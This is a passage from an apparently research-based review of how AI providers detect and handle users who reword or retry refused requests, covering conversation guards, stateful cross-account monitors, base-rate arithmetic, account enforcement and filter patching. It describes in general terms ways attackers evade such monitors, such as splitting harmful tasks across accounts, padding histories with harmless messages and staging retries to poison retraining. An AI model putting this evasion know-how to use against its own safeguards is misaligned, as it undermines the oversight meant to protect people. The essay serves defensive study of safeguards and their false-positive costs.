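*Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) shortens the guard's input by keeping only the user's messages and combining them into a single list. For Qwen3Guard, this cut the average input from 3,231 tokens to 173 and raised the share of attacks caught from 54.9% to 93.8%. The higher detection rate depended on marking the list items with hyphens, since the same model caught only 33.6% when they were numbered. LlamaGuard fell from 75.1% to about 24% with either format. The main results report only the share of attacks caught, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100%. In a smaller test that included 93 harmless conversations, LlamaGuard flagged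 about one of them.

Leaving out the model's replies also removes its refusals, so the guard can't distinguish a user who rewords a question because the model refused it from one who rewords it because the answer was poor. Kim acknowledges that the discarded replies may contain relevant context, such as the model starting to comply.

In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) address the problem of motive more directly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write out the best harmless and best hostile readings of the conversation before each reply, rate how plausible each is, and then answer, answer cautiously or decline. Across seven kinds of automated attack, 14.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 31.4% for the best alternative defence and 74.9% with no defence. The model still complied with 93.3% of the harmless but sensitive requests in tests of over-refusal.

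This is closer to what Ben needs, because the model has to consider that he may be telling the truth. But the warning signs it learns include academic reasons, claims of authority and continued pushing after a refusal, which are also common in honest explanations. The attacks came from programs that keep pursuing a harmful goal, and the harmless test requests were chosen for their sensitive topics, so neither group represents people who explain themselves after a mistaken refusal.

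### Counting repetitions

Some models do poorly even at applying a rule about repeated requests, which seems simpler than judging a user's motives. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) tested whether models could judge if a conversation followed a customer-service rule. Under the rule, a chatbot must send a set reply when a user "repeats or rephrases the same message 3 times". On 158 test conversations, accuracy ranged from 48%, about chance, to 96% for a small model that the researchers had trained for this task. GPT-4.1 got 90% right, but the smaller GPT-4.1 mini got only 58%.

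Deciding what counts as the same message is the hard part. In one training example, a user asks about a bet that combines several separate bets, called legs. The user asks whether adding legs increases the payout, whether adding legs decreases it, and whether removing legs lowers it. These could be three questions or one question in three forms. Two language models acting as judges disagreed, and after a round of debate each switched to the other's verdict. The system then replaced one of the questions with a clearly different one, so the ambiguous version never reached the training data.

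Even a perfect count measures only persistence and can't show whether the original refusal was right. A chatbot could use the count to decide when to ask what is missing from its answers or offer a human agent, which would help most people who keep asking. But repetition is also normal when nothing has gone wrong. In Kireyev's logs, most messages that followed an answer also went back to the earlier request, so a guard would at least have to check that a refusal came first.

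### How many flags would be correct

A detector that seems accurate can still be wrong most of the time if harmful conversations are rare. If π is the share of conversations that are harmful, *r* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* its false-positive rate, then

share of flags that are correct = πr ÷ [πr + (1 − π)f]

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves someone persistently seeking something harmful, and the detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 are harmful and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags are correct. If it wrongly flagged 0.05% of the harmless conversations instead, there would be about 50 false flags and 64% of all flags would be correct.

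This is why Corll's results look better than they would in practice. In that test, 81.5% of the flags were correct, but 5.5% of the conversations were attacks. If only one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, and the detection and false-positive rates stayed the same, about 7% of the flags would be correct.

Anthropic's 0.05% is a rate per query, so putting it straight into this formula would also be a mistake. If a harmless conversation had ten exchanges, each with an independent 0.05% chance of a false flag, about 0.5% of such conversations would contain at least one false flag. The share of correct flags would then drop from 64% to 15%. Errors within a conversation are probably related, so the actual drop would be smaller. Still, a guard that checks every turn has more chances to be wrong about people who talk for longer.

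A company could increase the share of flags that are correct by checking only conversations in which the model has already refused something. If 5% of those conversations were harmful, 83% of the flags would be correct even with a 1% false-positive rate. But the false-positive rate would probably rise, because harmless users who have just been refused look more like attackers than the average user does. None of the detectors described here has a published false-positive rate for these users, the group that matters most for retries.

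How accurate the flags need to be depends on what they trigger. If a flag only sends the exchange to a second classifier, as in Anthropic's system, it may be acceptable for 92% of flags to be wrong. If a flag ends the conversation, that error rate would mean most of the people cut off had done nothing wrong.

### The case for judging one message at a time

A single-turn guard needs less computation, and the amount doesn't grow with the conversation. On an ordinary processor, computing the signals that Mishra and colleagues use took 73 milliseconds per message in an eight-turn conversation and 1.7 seconds in one with 128 turns, because their software recalculates them from the beginning each time. Better engineering could reduce this, but some of the extra time comes from reading more text.

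Single-turn guards are also easier to test and explain. The same message usually gets the same result each time, and a company can tell a user which message caused a block. A conversation-level guard can block an acceptable question because of something the user said an hour earlier.

The privacy argument is weaker within a single conversation. The chatbot already has the whole text, so a guard on the same servers doesn't need to collect anything new. The privacy risk is greater if another company runs the guard, or if the provider keeps flagged transcripts for its staff to read.

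A more serious objection is that the peak score in Corll's formula never fades, so a single message that scores 0.7 blocks every later request in the same conversation, including one about the weather. Letting old scores decay would fix this, but a patient attacker could then wait for the score to fall. Mishra and colleagues recommend starting with a warning and a request to clarify the purpose, and ending the session only if the risk continues. That would let Ben explain himself, if the guard doesn't treat his explanation as a further sign of risk.

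If a policy prohibits certain instructions for everyone, the conversation history should make no difference, and a guard can simply check whether the reply contains them. Anthropic's experience shows that a reply can look harmless without its prompt, so the guard may need to read both, but that is still far less than reading everything the user has said. The full history is most useful when permission depends on the user's purpose, but in those cases a guard also has the most trouble telling an honest retry from a dishonest one.

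People can also clear the history by opening a new chat. This helps someone the guard has wrongly flagged, but it works just as well for a persistent attacker. Kireyev's matched pairs suggest that many retries may already happen this way, where a guard limited to one conversation can't detect them.

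## Tracking retries across conversations and accounts

A conversation-level guard checks only the current chat, so it cannot identify a query as a retry of one refused in an earlier chat. To recognise such retries, a provider needs a stateful defence, which stores queries from other conversations, or even other accounts, and uses them to evaluate each new query.

### Stateful detection in image classifiers

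The idea comes from research on image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows. Someone who wants a slightly altered picture to get the wrong label can send thousands of near-identical versions and watch how the label changes. Each picture looks ordinary, but the series doesn't. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed looking for the series:

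1. The service stores each account's recent queries for a limited time.
2. A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for pictures that look alike.
3. The service calculates the average distance between a new query and the 50 most similar stored ones.
4. If that distance is below a threshold, the service flags the account and can ban it.

They set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures would trigger a flag. Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but one triggered an average of 288 flags and the other 6,377. If every flag leads to a ban, the attacker needs hundreds or thousands of accounts to alter one picture. Both attacks triggered about one flag per 51 queries, which is as often as the detector can flag, because it needs 50 stored queries for its comparison and clears its memory after each flag.

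Someone who rewords a refused request twice sends far fewer than 50 queries. The method also misses attackers who prepare a picture on their own computer and send it once, just as it would miss a chatbot user who copies a finished prompt from a forum. A user's history can therefore reveal the trial and error behind a new wording, but not whether the user is reusing an existing one.

### Why similar questions cause false alarms

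Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved a limit on how well such detectors can work. In simplified form,

detection rate ≤ P(size of the attacker's change ≤ c × M ÷ (1 − f))

Here M is the average distance between two ordinary queries, and *f* is the chance that the detector mistakes two ordinary queries for an attack. The constant *c* is at least 1 and depends on how evenly the detector measures distance. If ordinary queries are close together (a small M), the detector must flag only very similar queries to avoid false alarms, so it misses attackers who vary their queries more.

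The formula is a loose guide to the size of the trade-off, since raising *f* from 0.1% to 1% increases the distance on the right-hand side by only 0.9%. The experiments are more informative. Hooda and colleagues tested two published detectors on up to a million images, and catching more attacks always meant more false alarms. Larger changes to the images made attacks harder to detect but gave the attacker less useful information about what to try next.

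That last point is less reassuring for text. A person rewording a request may get an answer with one large change instead of many tiny ones. Ordinary queries also resemble one another much more than the photographs in a varied collection do. Thousands of students get the same assignment, and a news story can prompt thousands of people to ask the same question on the same day. Even within one account, people return to the same project for weeks, so a retry detector also needs a record of refusals.

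Comparing requests across accounts makes false matches much more likely. Suppose a detector mistakes one in a million pairs of unrelated requests for an attack. If it compares a new request with 1,000 earlier ones from the same account, the chance of at least one false match is about 0.1%. If it compares the request with a million earlier ones from all accounts, and the errors are independent, the chance is 63%.

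### Judging a user by their history

A stateful defence can also record how suspicious earlier messages were. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who split a dangerous task into questions that look harmless individually. The researchers examined whether a detector could distinguish these from similar questions derived from material that leading models almost never refuse.

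Llama Guard 3 did little better than chance when classifying one message at a time, with an AUROC of 0.60. Training it on examples of the same attack raised this to 0.76. Brown and colleagues then tried classifying users instead of single messages. Using only a user's most recent messages failed when the attacker sent enough harmless ones in between, so they kept each user's most suspicious messages, up to 30 from a history of as many as 400, and used a model to classify them together. The AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.79 for the retrained Llama Guard and from 0.71 to 0.86 for a larger Llama model. Adding more harmless messages to an attacker's history could still raise the false-positive rate significantly.

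Keeping the worst messages may also be unfair to people who use a chatbot a lot. If 5% of an honest person's messages look mildly suspicious, someone who has sent 20 messages has one on file, while someone who has sent 400 has 20. The heavier user looks worse despite behaving the same way. The test can't measure how often this happens to real people, because its "users" were random draws from a pool of messages.

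### Looking for attacks across accounts

An attacker can spread the work over several accounts so that no single history looks suspicious. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built for this case. A standard monitor first scores how suspicious each request is, and software then groups the request with similar ones from all users. If the request scores high, or if its cluster contains enough moderately suspicious requests from different sessions, a second language model reads the cluster's most suspicious requests together and decides whether to allow the new one. About 99% of requests go through with almost no extra delay.

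The researchers hid simulated computer attacks among recordings of AI agents doing ordinary coding and web tasks. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the attack traffic | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times the attack traffic | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
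| 100 times the attack traffic | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times the attack traffic | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The monitor caught more attacks than the other at similar false-positive rates, but both did worse with more harmless traffic. In a test with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 1.47% means that about 400 harmless conversations include refusals. Attacks on a real service would presumably be far rarer than in this test.

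Six testers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, using 1,159 user IDs. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same attack in new sessions and under new IDs. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within one conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off. This is the best evidence that memory beyond a single chat helps against persistent retries, but it comes from skilled attackers who were trying to beat the monitor.

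The same mechanism could harm a stranger who asks about the same subject. Suppose the twenty members of Ben's reading group all ask the library's chatbot about the murderer on the same evening. Their messages form a tight cluster, many follow a refusal, and several contain the same explanation. A system that compares only content could treat the group as one person with twenty accounts. During testing, ambiguous examples that stayed in the monitor's memory too long caused many false alarms, so Brown and colleagues changed how the monitor selects evidence.

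Coordinated accounts often send different requests that fit together, whereas unrelated people who meet the same refusal tend to send similar ones. To tell them apart, a provider needs evidence beyond a shared topic, such as common payment details or one account using another's results. The experiment doesn't show how well the monitor does this, because its harmless traffic was mainly general coding and web tasks. The experiment also used a policy that prohibited standard security exercises, which many people do legitimately. The researchers chose that policy to get realistic test cases and don't recommend it for real services.

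### What happens to an account

OpenAI already uses information from beyond a single conversation. Its help page lists attempts to bypass safety filters among the reasons for an account warning. Further violations can lead to restrictions or permanent closure, though discussing a sensitive topic isn't enough by itself. Users can appeal warnings, suspensions and closures. The page doesn't explain when rewording a request becomes an attempt to bypass a filter, so someone like Ben can't tell whether a second or third explanation puts his account at risk.

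According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which mainly concerns violence, automated systems flag accounts or conversations and trained staff then review them. They consider the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because software may miss intent or nuance. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts.

When a request comes through an app built on OpenAI's models, OpenAI may not know which of the app's customers sent it. It recommends that developers attach a safety identifier, a code that stays the same for each customer. OpenAI currently restricts or blocks identifiers for suspicious biological or chemical activity. It may first delay replies while it runs extra checks. After what it considers a clear violation, it blocks the identifier completely, and it says it cannot currently unblock one. A customer blocked by mistake therefore has less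 protection than a ChatGPT user who can appeal. If an app repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI warns the developer and can cut off the whole organisation's access to the model, usually after seven days.

Identifiers can't link every user's retries across chats. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* suggests that developers send a session ID for people who haven't logged in. If the app creates a new ID for each session, the ID can't link a person's new attempts to those from earlier sessions.

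ChatGPT can also carry some safety information from one conversation to another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes about earlier warning signs, which the company keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious concerns. So far the notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI may extend the approach to biology or computer security. In difficult internal tests that spanned several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so the figures don't show how often ChatGPT still fails. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and an inaccurate note could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in a later conversation.

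### The cost of a long memory

A record that links a person's conversations reveals more than any one of them. Developers can hide a user's name by using a scrambled email address as a safety identifier, but the identifier must stay the same to be useful, so it still connects everything that person asks in the app. Chen and colleagues warned that storing queries for longer than necessary creates privacy risks, and their system could keep a compressed version of each picture instead of the original. A chatbot provider interested only in retries could similarly store a compressed version of each refused request for a day or so, and nothing else about the user's activity. That would miss slow attacks and attacks across accounts, but it would catch many people who retry in a new chat.

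People may also avoid legitimate questions if they think a refusal will count against them. A nurse might not ask about overdoses, or a novelist might give up on a violent scene after one refusal. These people would not appear in the retry statistics, which could make a filter look better than it is.

Appeals help only if people can find out what they did wrong. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer describes getting a warning and appealing with a full explanation of the project. The response did not identify which prompt or rule had triggered the warning, and the programmer no longer knew how to continue ordinary work safely. This is one person's account, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

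Chen and colleagues suggested waiting for a random number of queries before banning an account, to hide from attackers which query had triggered the detector. This delay would also make a mistaken ban harder to contest.

### Learning from retries without judging the user

A company can use retries to repair its filters without deciding whether anyone is an attacker. It would search its logs for refusals followed by an answer to a reworded version of the same request, group similar cases, and have people check them against the policy. If the policy allows the request, the refusal was a mistake; otherwise, the answer exposed a gap in the filter. In some cases both replies will be correct, because the user settled for something milder.

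This avoids much of the guesswork about motives. For claims that nobody can check, like Ben's, the company can set a general rule for each subject instead of judging each user.

*Clio* (2024) shows how a similar review can work with pooled data. Anthropic uses the system to study conversations with Claude. It groups chats by subject and compares how often the safety classifiers flag each group with how concerning another model rates it. This exposed false alarms about job applications, profile pictures and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* monsters. Groups that the model rated as concerning but the classifiers rarely flagged were possible gaps. However, the method compares two automated judgements and doesn't specifically look for retries.

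Pooling reduces the privacy risk but doesn't remove it. Clio removes personal details, drops small groups and checks its summaries for leaks, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026) reports that an attacker can still extract private information from such summaries. Dropping groups of fewer than, say, 50 chats also hides any gap that only 20 people have found. To find retries in new chats, a company must link each user's conversations at least briefly, although it could delete the link once it has matched the retry to the original request.

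Detecting refusals is also error-prone. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a search for typical refusal phrases agreed with human labels for 80% of 200 replies. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), people found a real answer in 27.2% of 500 replies that a language model had labelled as refusals. The error rate can be higher still when a company looks for pairs made up of a refusal and a later answer. Suppose software labels 1,000 replies as refusals, but 272 are really answers. If one in nine of the 728 real refusals leads to a retry, and half of those retries succeed, there are about 40 genuine pairs. If a third of the people who got the 272 answers ask a follow-up and get another answer, there are also about 91 false pairs, which is more than two-thirds of the total.

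Human review is therefore hard to skip. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes a more automatic method, which compares the probability a model assigns to each piece of its reply with and without the user's next message as context, and uses the difference as a training signal. This makes sense when someone points out that the model ignored an instruction. After a correct refusal, though, the next message may be a false excuse, and training on it could teach the model to give in. Even for ordinary feedback, Liu and colleagues found that training on the content of users' complaints helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

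### How quickly a company can repair a filter

A company can quickly close a gap once it has found one. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave several defences one example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. A language model wrote 1,000 more attempts in the style of each example. Retraining a guard model on these attempts cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and of new variants by more than 15.

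Every defence tested also refused more harmless messages, though the increase was minimal for the retrained guard. The test used WildChat messages with inappropriate content filtered out. The filtering probably removed many harmless requests that resemble prohibited ones, so the result may understate the effect on people who already get mistaken refusals.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Chinese technology company Sangfor uses to update the guard model in a working product. Staff confirm a weakness and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training messages, half harmful and half harmless. The system keeps all the messages that the current guard misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, adds some of the easier ones, and trains a new guard. It releases the new guard only if that guard does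 well on the new problem and is not much worse on earlier ones.

Between April and June 2026, this process closed 14 of 15 weaknesses. Each of the six that the paper examines took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, while the old method took 40 to 90 hours. Clymer and colleagues had assumed that their hypothetical company would patch its safeguards every 24 hours, which seems realistic for a small guard model, given Sangfor's times. But those times are measured from when staff begin to confirm a problem, and people may have been using the gap for weeks by then.

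The repairs also reduced both missed harmful requests and mistaken refusals. On gambling, Sangfor's original guard caught only 43% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 18% of harmless ones. After the update for that topic, it caught 99% and flagged 1.5%. On role-play, the original guard already caught 97% of harmful requests but flagged 67% of harmless ones, and the update reduced the second figure to 1.7% without lowering the first. Scores on six general safety tests changed by at most about three points. As in Karne's retraining experiment, a patch that includes similar harmless examples need not make a filter stricter for everyone.

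Sangfor's system handles only single messages or exchanges, so it doesn't learn from a refusal and the retry that follows. Ming and colleagues kept the human confirmation step because it makes the process harder to poison. A system that learned from retries would need similar protection, or people could send many staged retries to train it to treat a prohibited request as acceptable.

### Stricter filters and more retries

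A company that makes its filter stricter after every gap it finds will wrongly refuse more requests, and some of the refused users will retry. The table shows an invented example with a million harmless requests and 1,000 prohibited ones, in which one in nine refusals leads to a retry.

| Filter | Harmless requests refused | Prohibited requests refused | Retries of harmless requests | Retries of prohibited requests |
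|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 90% | 1,111 | 100 |
| Stricter | 2% | 95% | 2,222 | 106 |
| Fewer mistaken refusals | 0.5% | 90% | 556 | 100 |

The stricter filter nearly doubles the number of retries, and almost all the extra ones come from people with harmless requests. Prohibited requests fall from 8% of all retries to less than 5%, so retrying becomes weaker evidence of bad intent. If the company still treats retrying as suspicious, it will warn or suspend more innocent people.

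The stricter filter still reduces the number of prohibited requests that get an answer. It lets through 50 on the first attempt instead of 100, and the six additional retries can't make up that difference even if they all succeed. The change could backfire only if the additional harmless users who retry shared wordings that people with prohibited requests then copied. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens often enough to matter.

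Reducing mistaken refusals, by contrast, leaves fewer harmless retries in the logs for reviewers to sort through when they look for gaps. In the third row, prohibited requests make up 15% of retries.
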